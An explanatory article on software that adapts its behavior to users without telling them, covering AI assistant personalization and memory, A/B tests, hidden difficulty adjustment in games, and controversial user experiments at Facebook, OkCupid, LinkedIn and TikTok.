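# Undisclosed adaptation of a deployed AI's behavior toward users

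## What counts as undisclosed adaptation

Undisclosed adaptation occurs when deployed software treats users differently depending on who they are, what they have done or which group its operator has put them in, and the operator does not tell them. Deployed software is software that people already rely on for ordinary purposes. Game studios and social platforms adapted their products in this way before chatbots became common, and disputes over the practice began there. It now matters a good deal for AI assistants such as ChatGPT, because they write each answer afresh and users have no fixed page to compare it with.

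Regulators use similar words more narrowly. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain that "adaptiveness" in the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, refers to self-learning that lets a system's behavior change while in use. American medical regulators have approved software with "locked" algorithms, which, according to Health Data Management's *Researchers call on regulators to reduce risks of AI in medicine*, provide the same result each time and do not change with use. Both terms concern learning over time. A tutoring program that learns nothing after launch but explains fractions differently to boys and to girls has no adaptiveness in the Commission's sense, though it plainly adapts for the purpose of asking what users should know.

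### A definition

Take a tutoring app with 1,000 pupils, one of whom types a question. Call the question *x* and the answer *y*. Language models pick their words partly by chance, so the same question can produce different answers on different tries. What can stay the same from one try to the next is the distribution, that is, how probable each possible answer is. Two further things may shift that distribution. One is the user model *z*: whatever the app has stored or inferred about the pupil, such as skill, age or mood, including what it has gathered from earlier messages. The other is the arm *a*, the version of the app that an experiment has assigned to this pupil. In symbols:

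*y* ~ *P*(*y* | *x*, *z*, *a*)

The app draws the answer from a distribution *P* that may depend on the question, the user model and the arm. *P* is the app's rule for answering, and the software may revise it in response to users' ratings, clicks or departures.

A system is non-adaptive if, for any given question, changing *z* or *a* does not change the distribution, and if users' reactions do not change *P*. This definition does not depend on intent, so an operator may have designed the difference or may be unaware of it.

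*Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly the same test for the part that concerns *z*. By its definition, a user's background matters if, for at least one pair of backgrounds, setting it to one rather than the other would change the distribution of answers. The background has to be set because pupils with good and bad records also ask different questions, so simply comparing the two groups would be misleading.

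The opening example from Jin and colleagues shows a problem with the phrase "for any given question". Someone asks what color a football is. The spelling "color" suggests that the user is American, so the answer is brown, while for a user who writes "colour" the answer is black and white. The AI's user model comes from the question itself, so a test that keeps the exact wording fixed can't detect the difference. Jin and colleagues instead rewrite each question in the style of another group, keep its meaning, and compare the paired answers. So *x* has to stand for what the user asks, while spelling and slang count as evidence about the user. This distinction is not always clear, because wording is sometimes part of the meaning.

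Cues of this kind can change a model's answers even when the user never states the trait they suggest. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) built pairs of conversations on the same topics, one containing hints such as foods or hobbies and one neutral, and ended both with the same request for five films. They tested hints at nine demographic groups on five models. Recommendations shifted significantly for four to seven of the groups, depending on the model. Hints that the user was Black or a child shifted the recommendations of all five models, while hints that the user was white shifted those of none. These were small models, so the results are weak evidence of the size of the effect in today's leading assistants.

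### Four sources of difference

If all 1,000 pupils ask the app on the same evening how to add 1/3 and 1/4, its answers can differ for four reasons.

The first is personalization, which works through *z*. *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), defines it as a system adapting its behavior to information that it has, or can infer, about an individual user. The study built two kinds, one that gave the model a running summary of the person's earlier conversations and one that gave it a summary of a questionnaire the person had filled in. Both summaries went into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model processes before the user's message. A user model can therefore be just a paragraph of text. Suppose that in the tutoring app this paragraph contains the words "struggles with fractions" for 300 pupils. Those pupils get a fully worked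 solution nine times out of ten. The other 700 get a fully worked solution two times out of ten and a hint the rest of the time.

Random assignment works through *a* and does not depend on anything about the pupil. The software randomly gives 500 pupils answers that open with a word of encouragement and 500 pupils answers without it.

Learning from reactions changes the rule *P*. Pupils can tap a thumbs-up, and each night the software makes the style with the most taps more likely. Pupils prefer answers that give the result, 7/12, in the first line, so over a month the share of answers that do this rises from 30% to 60%. Comparing two pupils on the same evening would not reveal this change, because the same rule applies to both. The change also affects pupils who never rated anything.

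The last source is switching. A classifier, a program that sorts requests or users into categories, checks each message for signs of cheating on a test. A router, the software that decides which model answers a request, passes suspicious messages to a smaller model that only gives hints. The name on the screen stays the same. Switching counts as adaptation whatever the classifier reads, because what the pupil typed changed which system answered and the pupil has no way to notice. If the classifier reads only the message, everyone who types the same words gets the smaller model, and the formula above would wrongly class the app as non-adaptive. If it also reads the pupil's history, *z* enters the formula, which then classes the app as adaptive.

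These sources pile up. Two skill labels, two arms and two models already make eight versions of the app on a single evening. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, puts the general point as a distinction between a model and a deployed system: one and the same model can behave differently across regions, groups of users, account states, product tiers and dates, depending on the software around it. He describes one such layer mathematically. Before the system picks its next word *w*, the layer adds a score to every candidate:

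*P*served(*w*) ∝ *P*model(*w*) × exp[*λ* · *s*(*w*, *x*, *u*, *e*)]

The score *s* may depend on information about the user, *u*, and on an aim of the operator, *e*. *λ* sets the strength of the adjustment, and at zero the user gets the unadjusted model. A layer like this can make an answer less likely without ruling it out, so the user has no refusal to notice. Camargo's paper is conceptual, and he says it does not establish that any major provider secretly steers answers this way for political or commercial ends.

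### How an A/B test works

Companies use random assignment constantly, and its logic recurs in disputes about experiments on users. *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests* (Kohavi and Longbotham, 2023) describes the standard set-up. The operator splits users at random into two arms, a control arm that gets the existing version and a treatment arm that gets a changed version. Each user stays in the same arm on later visits. The operator logs what users do and compares the arms on an outcome metric, ideally a single measure fixed in advance. The estimated effect is the metric's average in the treatment arm minus its average in the control arm.

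Random assignment makes the comparison fair. Because pupils do not choose their group, both groups have similar numbers of keen and reluctant pupils, so a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the change itself.

Suppose the app measures exercises finished per week, and pupils average 12.6 with encouragement and 12.0 without, a difference of 0.6 exercises, or 5%. But pupils vary a lot. If the standard deviation is 6 exercises, a difference at least this large would appear about one time in nine even if encouragement had no effect, so the test is weak evidence that encouragement works. Kohavi and Longbotham recommend at least thousands of users for a test, and with 10,000 pupils the same difference would be convincing. They also recommend regular A/A tests, in which both groups get the same version. At the usual 95% confidence level, about one A/A test in twenty should show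 a statistically significant difference by chance, and a much higher rate means there is a fault in the testing system.

A large company runs many tests at once. *Assign Experiment Variants at Scale in Online Controlled Experiments* (Li, Jamkhande and colleagues, 2022) describes hundreds if not thousands of simultaneous tests, each with millions of users, whose assignments must be independent of one another. The symbol *a* is then a long list of arms, one for each test. Ten two-arm tests would give the tutoring app 1,024 possible combinations, more than it has pupils, and over a third of the pupils would have a combination that no other pupil had.

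Testing can continue after a launch. A holdback group consists of users whom the operator keeps on the old version once everyone else has the new one. Spotify's *What is a Holdback?* gives 1% to 5% of users as the common size and explains the motive. A 3% gain in a two-week test might shrink to 1% after three months as the novelty wears off, and without a holdback nobody would find out. The users held back go without something that a test has already favored. In the app, that would be at most 50 pupils, who would see no change.

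### What it means to disclose

An operator can tell users that adaptation happens, what it changes, what data it uses, and what it is for. "We personalize your experience" covers only the first, while "You missed four of your last five fraction questions, so answers now include full working, to help you finish the unit" covers all four. Some of this information should not be public. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) proposes two layers of disclosure, with the type of personalization open to everyone and the specifics open only to the user they concern.

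The timing of a disclosure matters as much as its content. A general notice is a statement in the terms of service, a privacy policy or a system card (a developer's published report on a model) that a kind of adaptation may happen. A notice at the time informs users while an adaptation is affecting them. *Intelligent Front-End Personalization* (2026) describes a simple version for websites, in which a tooltip or banner appears whenever the software rearranges the page based on what it has inferred from a user's behavior.

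Disclosing an adaptation is different from giving the "just-in-time" notices recommended by the ICO, Britain's data protection authority. These notices, according to the ICO's *What methods can we use to provide privacy information?*, appear when a person provides a piece of information, but the adaptation may come months later. A pupil could see a clear notice when she enters her age in September and not know in March that her age is why the app skips certain topics. Schaub (2019) lists other options for giving notice between collection and use, including periodic reminders, persistent indicators and notices on demand.

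General notices have a poor record on their own. Schaub, Balebako and colleagues observe in *A Design Space for Effective Privacy Notices* that users ignore privacy policies because the policies are often neither usable nor useful. The ICO wants the top layer of a notice to warn people early and prominently about any use of their data that they would find unexpected or objectionable. It therefore makes sense to treat disclosure as a matter of degree. Adaptation without any notice is fully undisclosed, while adaptation under a general notice alone is in a sense disclosed to the public, though individual users still cannot tell whether it is happening to them.

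### What falls outside

An ordinary version update changes the answers for all 1,000 pupils on the same night. It may well deserve an announcement, but it treats all pupils alike. It also has no comparison group, although Kohavi and Longbotham write that "Shipping code is, in fact, an experiment", since the operator watches the metrics afterwards and withdraws the change if they fall. They are right about the operator's motives. The distinction between an update and a test is less clear in two cases. During a gradual rollout, while 100 pupils have the new version and 900 do not, it matters which version a pupil has, and the pupils are in something very like a test. And if developers retrain the app on pupils' ratings and release the result as a new version, they have also learned from pupils' reactions, but more slowly.

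Chance variation between answers does not count either, and it makes real adaptation hard to see. When all 1,000 pupils ask about 1/3 and 1/4, about 270 of the 300 with the "struggles" label get a full solution, but so do about 140 of the others. A pupil who receives one has roughly a one-in-three chance of not carrying the label. Two friends comparing screens would learn next to nothing. (Yan and colleagues removed the problem by making their models always take the most probable word.)

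Adaptation that the user requests is exempt. A pupil who sets the app to "explain as if I were ten" has changed *z*, and the answers change with it, but she knows what is happening and why. The exemption does not cover changes she didn't ask for, such as the app dropping harder topics because it also treats the setting as a sign of her age.

### Two hard cases

When a tutor simplifies an explanation because a pupil is struggling, this is adaptation under the formula, since the pupil's earlier mistakes are part of *z*. Human tutors do this all the time, and one who didn't would be a bad tutor. *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (2026), on AI advice for autistic users, makes a similar point about bias: advice should differ in some ways when a user discloses autism, and what matters is the user's control over how the disclosure shapes it. In an open conversation, the pupil sees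 her wrong answers and the simpler explanations that follow, and she can say that she is ready to move on. This is close to notice at the time, even without a banner.

If the app instead quietly sets her easier exercises and reports "unit complete" in the same words it uses for everyone else, the adjustment may be just as kind, but she, her parents and her teacher will draw a false conclusion from the report. The label may also carry over into the next school year. A reasonable test is whether knowing about the adaptation would change what people conclude from the output or do next. It would change little in the open conversation but a lot with the progress report, so not mentioning the adaptation in the report counts as undisclosed adaptation.

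The memory feature is harder to classify, because a user can agree to it, and the operator can give a general notice, without the user knowing what it stores. A pupil who switches it on in September may have forgotten about it by March. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had stored about its users and found that only 84, about 4%, followed an explicit request to store or change something. It identified requests by trigger words such as "remember", so it will have missed some that were phrased differently. A larger study, *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), found a similar share, under 5% of 7,051 memory updates, and contrasted it with the assurance in OpenAI's help pages that "You're in control of what ChatGPT remembers". OpenAI's documentation also said that ChatGPT may save useful details without a request. People may not have that in mind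 when they paste in a document or ask for help with an email, and *FORGETMENOT* (2026) notes that they can reveal personal details this way without expecting the system to keep them.

The adaptation happens when the system uses what it has stored, so disclosing the storage is only part of disclosing the adaptation. One participant in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) complained that the system reports an updated memory but "won't tell you which memory was used". *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) connects this to a measurable effect, in which AI agents cited sources that matched users' preferences or party affiliations, while users are often unaware of how much such systems store about them. So even when a system discloses its memory feature, it doesn't tell users when a memory they have forgotten influences a particular answer. A short line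 beside the answer, such as "using: struggles with fractions", would largely solve this problem.

Disclosure alone would not give the pupil a way to object. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted decisions, participants clearly noticed when the AI drew on their personal context, but their rankings still moved toward its recommendation. A pupil who reads the disclosed line and thinks it is out of date needs a button to delete it.

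## Difficulty adjustment in games

Dynamic difficulty adjustment is the automatic change of a game's difficulty in response to the player's performance. Games have included it since at least 1981 (Robb and Zhang, 2022, *Performance-Based Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment and Player Experience in a 2D Digital Game*). It is meant to solve the problem that any fixed difficulty will bore some players and defeat others. A menu with "easy" and "hard" settings addresses the same problem openly, because the player asks for the change. Automatic adjustment is often hidden from the player, and some designers believe it works only when hidden.

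### The loop

The software repeatedly measures how the player is doing, uses the measurements to estimate something about the player, and changes a parameter of the game. In Meteor Shower, a small game that Robb and Zhang built, the player moves a character along the bottom of the screen to catch stars and dodge meteors. Every five seconds, the software calculates the share of recent meteors that the player avoided and the player's score as a share of the stars that have fallen so far in the level. If either rate is below 100%, the meteors slow down by one step; otherwise, they speed up by one step.

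Commercial games change other things, such as the number of enemies or the supplies a player finds. Hamlet, a research system built on the engine of the shooter Half-Life, predicted when a player was about to run short of supplies and intervened before it happened.

The loop's effect on a player depends on its target. Most research aims for the right level of challenge and draws on the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's idea of flow, a state of complete absorption that people reach when a task is about as hard as they can manage. For this, the software needs to estimate the player's skill. Another possible target is continued play, which requires estimating how likely the player is to quit, known in the industry as churn risk. The two aims often lead to the same adjustment, since bored and frustrated players leave. They can also lead to different adjustments, and two papers from Electronic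 Arts (EA), a large American game publisher, show where this happens.

### Difficulty that maximizes play

Xue, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment for Maximized Engagement in Digital Games*, criticized earlier systems for rescuing players from a bad moment without asking what would keep them in the game longest. They modeled a game made of levels, where a player at level *k* on attempt *t* can win and move up, lose and try again, or quit. Let *w* be the chance of winning the round, and let *c*W and *c*L be the chances of quitting after a win and after a loss. The expected number of rounds from that point on is then

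*R*(*k*, *t*) = 1 + *w*(1 − *c*W) · *R*(*k*+1, 1) + (1 − *w*)(1 − *c*L) · *R*(*k*, *t*+1)

The 1 counts the current round, the second term covers players who win and stay, and the third covers players who lose and stay. The software chooses *w* at every level and attempt, within limits set by the designers, to make *R*(1, 1), the total for a new player, as large as possible. It works backwards from the last level.

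Because *R* rises or falls in a straight line with *w*, the best value of *w* is always one of its two limits, so the system should serve either the easiest permitted round or the hardest. Suppose that players who move up will play 100 more rounds on average and players who retry will play 101, and that 2% quit after a win and 4% after a loss. Moving up is worth 0.98 × 100 = 98 rounds and retrying is worth about 97, so the player gets the easiest round. If only 2.5% quit after a loss, retrying is worth about 98.5 rounds and the player gets the hardest one. The calculation includes no measure of whether the challenge is comfortable. Xue and colleagues say they count rounds partly because this stops the system from rushing players to the end of the game by making it too easy.

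Researchers tested the system in an EA mobile game in which players line up three pieces of the same color. A random seed from 0 to 99 sets the starting layout of the pieces. On one level, players won 75% of rounds with the easiest seed and 15% with the hardest, so the system can change the difficulty by choosing the seed, without changing the level's stated goal. In A/B tests over about six months, players with adjusted difficulty played 4% to 8% more rounds a day and spent 4% to 9% more time in the game than players with random seeds. In-game revenue did not change significantly.

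A later experiment did find an effect on revenue. Ascarza, Netzer and Runge (2025), in *Personalized game design for improved user retention and monetization in freemium games*, studied about 330,000 players of a similar puzzle game. All had played fewer than 20 rounds in the previous week, which the company took as a sign that they might quit. Some, chosen at random, got easier boards, and the rest got the usual ones. On the first day, the easier boards raised the share of rounds won from 37% to 51%, and the share of players who returned the next day from 29.5% to 32.2%. Over a month, players with easier boards played about ten more rounds each. They also spent more, although the company had expected easier boards to reduce spending. They were less likely to use a paid aid in each round, but they stayed longer and were more willing to pay to skip the five-day waits the game imposes every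 20 levels.

### Opponents chosen for continued play

In a game between people, the opponent sets the difficulty. Matchmaking software usually pairs players of similar skill, on the assumption that close matches are the most enjoyable. Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues (2017), in *EOMM*, a paper mostly by EA staff, proposed engagement-optimized matchmaking instead. Write *c*(*i*, *j*) for the probability that player *i* stops playing for a while after a match against player *j*. The software looks for the set of pairings *M* that makes the total as small as possible:

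*M*\* = arg min over *M* of Σ [*c*(*i*, *j*) + *c*(*j*, *i*)], summed over all pairs (*i*, *j*) in *M*

To estimate *c*, the software uses both players' skill to predict who will probably win, and each player's recent history to predict how a win, loss or draw would affect their risk of quitting. In data from one EA game, 5.1% of players who had just lost three matches in a row stopped playing for at least a week. The figure was about 2.7% after two losses and a win, 3.7% after three wins, and 4.9% after two wins and a loss.

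These figures show why matchmaking that minimizes the risk of players quitting need not produce fair matches. Suppose Ana has lost twice and Ben has won twice. If Ana wins their match, their combined risk is 2.7 + 4.9 = 7.6%. If Ben wins, it is 5.1 + 3.7 = 8.8%. The total is lower when Ana gets an opponent she will probably beat, such as Ben if he is the weaker player. Neither of them would know that the software had paired them because Ana was likely to win. Chen and colleagues show that pairing equally skilled players is optimal only under special conditions. If the risk depends only on the result of the match, equal pairing is best when two draws cause fewer players to quit than a win and a loss do, and worst when they cause more to quit.

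The evidence that this works is weak. Chen and colleagues ran a simulation based on 36.9 million real matches. For pools of 200 to 500 waiting players, their method kept 0.3% to 0.9% more players per round than skill-based pairing, but with 100 players it kept slightly fewer. The simulation used the same prediction model to choose the pairs and to decide who quit, so it tests the pairing method but not whether real players would behave as predicted. Players on a losing streak may differ from others in ways that a win would not change.

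Chen and colleagues note that an operator can replace the objective with another measure, such as time played or spending. A player would see no sign of the change on the screen. They also suggest uses outside games, including one-to-one online tutoring. Whether users return can likewise serve as a training signal for chatbots.

### Does the adjustment have to be hidden?

Xue and colleagues required that difficulty adjustments be invisible to players. They argue that if a game lowered its target score after several failures, players would notice when they tried again and would feel less accomplished even if they finally won. This is plausible, and another argument for secrecy is that players who know that losing brings easier boards might exploit the rule by losing on purpose.

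But the first argument is about what a player can see during play. Developers can tell players beforehand that a game changes its boards, even if the changes are imperceptible. The claim that players must not know at all is much stronger, and experimenters have tested it directly.

Denisova and Cairns (2019), in *Player experience and deceptive expectations of difficulty adaptation in digital games*, recruited 120 people to play Nightmares, a shooting game in which a boy fights off zombie toys for 90 seconds. Half the players had a standard clock, while the other half had one that ran faster or slower depending on their score, too subtly for them to notice. Within each half, 20 players got no information about the clock, 20 were told that it adjusted to their performance, and 20 were also told how. This information was false for players with the standard clock. Afterwards, everyone filled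 in a questionnaire on immersion, the feeling of being absorbed in a game.

Players with the adaptive clock felt more immersed, and so did players who had read about an adaptive clock, whether or not they had one. Denisova and Cairns report effect sizes as partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that a factor explains after setting aside what the other factors explain. It was 0.164 for the clock and 0.082 for the information. The interaction between the two, which would show whether knowing about the clock weakened its benefit, was 0.002 and far from significant (*p* = 0.88).

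The effect of information is less uniform than the paper's summary suggests. Only the players with the full explanation differed significantly from those with none (*p* = 0.015). Players who knew only that the clock adapted fell in between, and their difference from the uninformed group could be due to chance (*p* = 0.093). Informed players also scored higher on average (408 points with partial information and 384 with full, against 336 with none), but only the difference between partial and no information was significant. Some said they had tried to use the clock to gain time. So the worry about exploitation has some basis, although here exploitation seems to have made the game more absorbing.

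A second study tested whether the effect of being told about difficulty adaptation would wear off. Sixty people played Trick or Treat, a game about collecting candy while monsters attack, for two ten-minute sessions. In the adaptive version, collecting most of the candy made the next level harder, and dying made the current one easier. Half the players were told about the adaptation, again whether or not their version had it. The effect size was 0.146 for being told and 0.160 for the adaptation itself. Denisova and Cairns had predicted that the effect of being told would fade, but it was about as strong after 20 minutes as after ten.

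These results count against the strong claim. In both studies, players knew about the adaptation but it was hard to notice during play, and total immersion scores showed no sign that knowing about it spoiled the benefit. However, the studies can't rule out a moderate loss. The estimated interaction in the second study was 0.031, and by a standard power calculation, an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size would require roughly 245 players, four times as many as took part.

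### Learning about it afterwards

Designers who keep an adjustment secret risk players finding out later. *Dynamic difficulty adjustment in single-player games*, a master's thesis from Aalto University in Finland, reports a study in which some players learned about the adjustment before a game and others only afterwards. Among players of the "achiever" type, who care most about winning and completing things, 22.6% said that learning of it afterwards diminished their sense of achievement. This figure measures the effect of late discovery, though such findings are sometimes cited as a reason for secrecy. Players who knew beforehand found the game 15% more challenging than those who did not, which does not suggest that they felt coddled. The thesis recommends mentioning the adjustment in marketing materials so that people can choose the kind of game they want.

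By contrast, *Assistance in Games* (Lusty, 2026), a student project, reports that invisible help always improved players' experience and preserved their sense of challenge. The project compared three versions of a platform game, with no help, invisible help and visible help. The result fits with Xue and colleagues' point about levers. On-screen help reminds players at each step that they need it, which a sentence on the game's settings page would not do.

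It is also unclear how much enjoyment adaptive difficulty adds that would need protecting. Robb and Zhang recruited 300 people online, randomly assigned them to play Meteor Shower with adaptive difficulty, constant difficulty or difficulty that rose with every level, and kept the data of 221. Median scores out of eight were 5.05, 4.61 and 3.74 respectively, and the adaptive group's lead was significant. Enjoyment and flow did not differ significantly. The adaptive group's higher scores also mean less than they seem to, because slower meteors are easier to dodge. In addition, the researchers removed people whose meteors had quickly dropped to the lowest speed and stayed near it, because they probably weren't playing. This filter could be applied only to the adaptive group, and it may have removed some weak players.

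Players may still care about being in control. *How to Present Game Difficulty Choices?* (Smeddinck, Mandryk and colleagues, 2016) compared automatic adjustment with two manual methods, a menu and a choice built into the game world. In the first of two studies, 40 people steered a bird upward in 60-second rounds. The method affected how much autonomy players felt they had, but automatic adjustment did not noticeably change their overall experience. Most players still said they preferred to choose for themselves, a preference that measures of enjoyment alone would miss.

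These laboratory games are all short, low-stakes and new to the player. In twenty minutes, a player can't build up a reputation, spend money over several months or discover that a hard-won victory months earlier came from an easy board. The field experiments by Xue and colleagues and by Ascarza and colleagues were large and long enough, but neither had an arm in which the operator told players about the adjustment. So nobody has measured how disclosure affects a game that people have played for a year. The existing evidence gives no good reason to expect that disclosure would ruin such a game.

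### The disputes over EA and Activision

In November 2020, three players filed a class action against EA in a federal court in California. They alleged that EA secretly adjusted difficulty in the Ultimate Team modes of its FIFA, Madden and NHL sports games, where players assemble a team partly by buying packs with random contents. They claimed the adjustment made good teams play worse than they should so that people would buy more packs. EA denied it. The plaintiffs dropped the suit in early 2021, so no court ruled on the facts. EA said they dropped it after it gave them detailed technical information and access to its engineers, and that its difficulty-adjustment technology had never been in those games and never would be.

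The suspicion had some basis, since EA had published the two 2017 papers and applied for a patent. According to Patent Arcade's *U.S. Patent no. 10,286,323*, the patent, issued in 2019, covers changing a level's difficulty by selecting a seed value, with the aim of keeping users engaged for longer. This closely resembles the method that Xue and colleagues used in the puzzle game. A patent shows that a company has described a method, but not which games, if any, use it.

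The evidence for the economic part of the allegation is mixed. In the puzzle game that Ascarza and colleagues studied, players were more likely to spend money on harder levels, which is the pattern the plaintiffs had in mind. Yet when the company made boards easier at random, total spending rose. A publisher that wanted more revenue from players about to quit would have earned more by helping them win. That result may not carry over to a competitive football game, where buying a pack gives a player an advantage over other people.

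Some players of Activision's online shooter series Call of Duty, often skilled ones, have complained for years that matching opponents by skill turns every casual game into a contest. In July 2024 the company published a paper, *The Role of Skill in Matchmaking*, with the results of a test from earlier that year. It had reduced the weight of skill in matchmaking for half the players of Modern Warfare III in North America without telling them. Compared with the control group, the most skilled 10% of these players returned to the game at a higher rate, and the other 90% returned at a lower rate. Activision argued that if it made the change permanent, weaker players would leave first, those just above them would then become the weakest and leave too, and matches would eventually get worse for everyone.

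These numbers suggest that skill-based matching serves most players, but that the skilled players who complain are right that it hurts them. However, Activision mainly measured whether players came back, which is also what engagement-optimized matchmaking maximizes, and players can return to a game they enjoy less. The test was also an undisclosed adaptation, and it raises the same consent issue as other experiments on users.

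### Secrecy or purpose

The Call of Duty complaint shows that people can object to an adaptation they know about. Players have long known that skill affects their matches, and a fuller explanation did not resolve the conflict over whether matchmaking should serve those who gain from close matches or those who gain from easy ones. The adaptation's purpose also mattered in the EA case. The plaintiffs would have had little reason to sue if they had believed that a hidden mechanism was helping struggling players enjoy the game, and players in the Trick or Treat study generally considered that kind of adaptation fair.

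Secrecy was harmful because players could not check the purpose of any adjustment. A losing streak in FIFA looks the same whether it comes from bad luck, a better opponent or an adjusted game, so the plaintiffs could not tell from their own matches which was the cause. EA says it took a lawsuit and conversations with its engineers to settle the matter, and ordinary players still have only the company's word. Secrecy also harms honest publishers, because they can't easily prove that they don't secretly adjust their games.

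A notice saying only "difficulty adapts to you" would therefore leave out the purpose of the adaptation, which is the part people are most likely to object to. The notice would be equally true of Meteor Shower, of the system that maximizes rounds played, and of a version that maximizes spending. The experiments on disclosure do not test how players react to the purpose, since Denisova and Cairns told players that the game responded to their performance but never that it was meant to keep them playing. An experiment could measure how much of the objection comes from the purpose by giving all players the same adjusted boards, then telling half that the aim was to match their skill and the other half that it was to make them play longer.

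## Experiments on users and the disputes over them

Most A/B tests, like Activision's change to matchmaking, are routine and attract little attention outside the companies that run them. A few have become scandals, though not always the ones that affected users most. The best known is still a study Facebook ran in 2012.

### Facebook and emotional contagion

For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed the News Feed, the stream of friends' posts on its front page, for 689,003 users. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes the experiment, which tested whether moods spread between friends online.

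Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a list of such words. One group of users saw fewer positive posts, and another saw fewer negative ones. Each time these users opened the feed, the software left out each post of the relevant kind with a probability between 10% and 90%, depending on the user. Each group had its own control group, whose feeds lost a similar share of posts at random. The researchers then counted the emotional words in what the users in all four groups wrote.

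Users who saw fewer positive posts used, on average, one fewer positive word per thousand and very slightly more negative words. Users who saw fewer negative posts changed in the opposite direction. The largest effects were a fiftieth of a standard deviation (Cohen's *d* = 0.02). A randomly chosen user from the group with fewer positive posts would have used fewer positive words than one from its control group about 50.6% of the time. The researchers could detect such a small difference only because each group had about 155,000 members. Counting words is also a crude measure of mood, since "not happy" contains a positive word.

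Facebook did not tell the users about the experiment. Kramer and colleagues wrote that people had given informed consent by accepting the company's data use policy when they opened an account. The journalist Kashmir Hill then found that Facebook had added research to the policy four months after the experiment. In July 2014 the journal, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, published an expression of concern, in which its editor wrote that Facebook's practices may have been "not fully consistent with the principles of obtaining informed consent". The journal did not retract the paper or question the results. Kramer apologized for the anxiety the paper had caused, and that October Facebook announced stricter internal review of research on sensitive subjects.

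The tiny average effect is a reasonable defense against the claim that Facebook made hundreds of thousands of people miserable, but it doesn't show that nobody was harmed. If a few hundred users who were already depressed had felt much worse, an average over 155,000 people would hardly have moved. The paper gives viewing Facebook in English as the only condition for inclusion and describes no attempt to exclude children or people at particular risk.

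### OkCupid's false scores and LinkedIn's suggestions

A month after the Facebook paper appeared, Christian Rudder, a co-founder of the dating site OkCupid, defended such tests in a blog post called *We Experiment On Human Beings!* (2014). OkCupid calculates a match percentage from users' answers to questions. Rudder wanted to know whether the percentage predicted how well people got on, or whether they got on because the site had told them they would. So OkCupid took pairs with a true score of 30% and told some of them it was 90%.

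OkCupid counted an exchange of four messages as a conversation. When pairs with a 30% match score saw their real score, about 10% of first messages led to a conversation. When such pairs saw a false score of 90%, about 17% did. The figure was 20% for pairs who really matched at 90% and saw that score. Much of the score's apparent success therefore came from suggestion. OkCupid told the users their correct scores afterwards, while Facebook made no comparable disclosure to the users in its experiment.

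OkCupid had good reason to ask whether its match score had any value of its own, and the answer was unflattering. But it gave people false scores when they were relying on them to choose whom to meet. It could instead have hidden the score from some pairs. If 90% pairs still had more conversations than 30% pairs, the score would have some value of its own.

Between 2015 and 2019, LinkedIn tested versions of "People You May Know", the feature that suggests new contacts, on more than 20 million members. Some versions suggested more close contacts and others more distant ones, but LinkedIn didn't tell members anything false. Rajkumar, Saint-Jacques and colleagues (2022) later used the results in *A causal test of the strength of weak ties* to study how people find work. During the tests, members formed about two billion new connections, and 600,000 of the members started new jobs. Moderately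 weak ties, meaning contacts with whom a member shared only a few acquaintances, helped people change jobs the most, and the strongest ties helped the least.

Members did not know they were in a test. When the *New York Times* reported on the study, LinkedIn said it had complied with its user agreement and privacy policy. The study drew some criticism, but far less than Facebook's. The stakes were arguably higher, because a member whose version suggested the wrong sort of contact may have missed a job, which matters more than the change of one word in a thousand in the Facebook study. In LinkedIn's favor, nobody knew beforehand which version would help more, and the company had to suggest somebody. Public anger seems to depend heavily on whether a test sounds like manipulation, so it is a poor guide to how much harm a test could do.

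### TikTok's holdback group

TikTok predicts which videos will hold a viewer's attention and plays them one after another. Someone who lingers on sad videos can end up seeing little else, which TikTok calls a filter bubble. In December 2021 the company announced that it was testing ways to avoid recommending clusters of similar videos that could be harmful in large numbers. It did not say that about 10% of its US users would go without this protection, as Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal point out in a letter of August 19, 2026 (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2026).

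The senators wrote in response to an article by Olivia Carville in *Bloomberg Businessweek* two weeks earlier. Carville had obtained a confidential document that TikTok had handed over in social media litigation and a court had sealed. Carville (2026) quotes the main passages in *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment*. According to The Next Web's *TikTok kept a safety fix from 15 million US users "by design"*, TikTok staff wrote the document, a 14-page review, in March 2023, after Businessweek had asked the company about teen safety.

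The review concerns the account of Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from Bayport, New York, who died by suicide in February 2022. On January 25 of that year, TikTok had randomly selected his account for the holdback group in what it calls a "backtest". Staff examined the 7,563 videos he had seen in his last two weeks, about 540 a day, and found that 73% had themes such as sadness or personal struggles but did not break TikTok's rules. Almost 10% did break them. *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users* (Reddick, 2026) reports that these videos broke the rules against normalizing suicide or self-harm.

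### What the document shows

According to the review, the "onslaught" of dark videos occurred because TikTok's protections "did not take effect on this user by design". Staff described the decision to have a holdback group as "a delicate balance" between keeping users safe and being able to measure how a change affected the number of daily active users and other core metrics. They recommended cutting future groups from 10% of users to under 1% and shortening such tests from as much as a year to seven days.

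Several widely repeated claims, including the number of people involved, go further than these passages. The document gives only a share of users, and Carville writes that 10% "would have been" approximately 15 million people at the time. The staff calculated that a 1% group would leave at least 1.8 million Americans without the update, which implies a larger user base, perhaps because they were using a later count.

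The senators write that TikTok withheld the protection "in order to determine whether protecting users would impact its financial bottom-line". The sentence about daily active users partly supports this, since it shows that TikTok accepted reduced safety in order to measure engagement. It doesn't show that engagement was the only thing TikTok measured, or that the company would have dropped the safeguard if engagement had fallen. Pixel Envy's *A TikTok A/B Test Proves It Is Responsible for What Users See* raises that possibility as a question. None of these reports gives the experiment's results on engagement or on exposure to harmful videos, both of which the senators requested.

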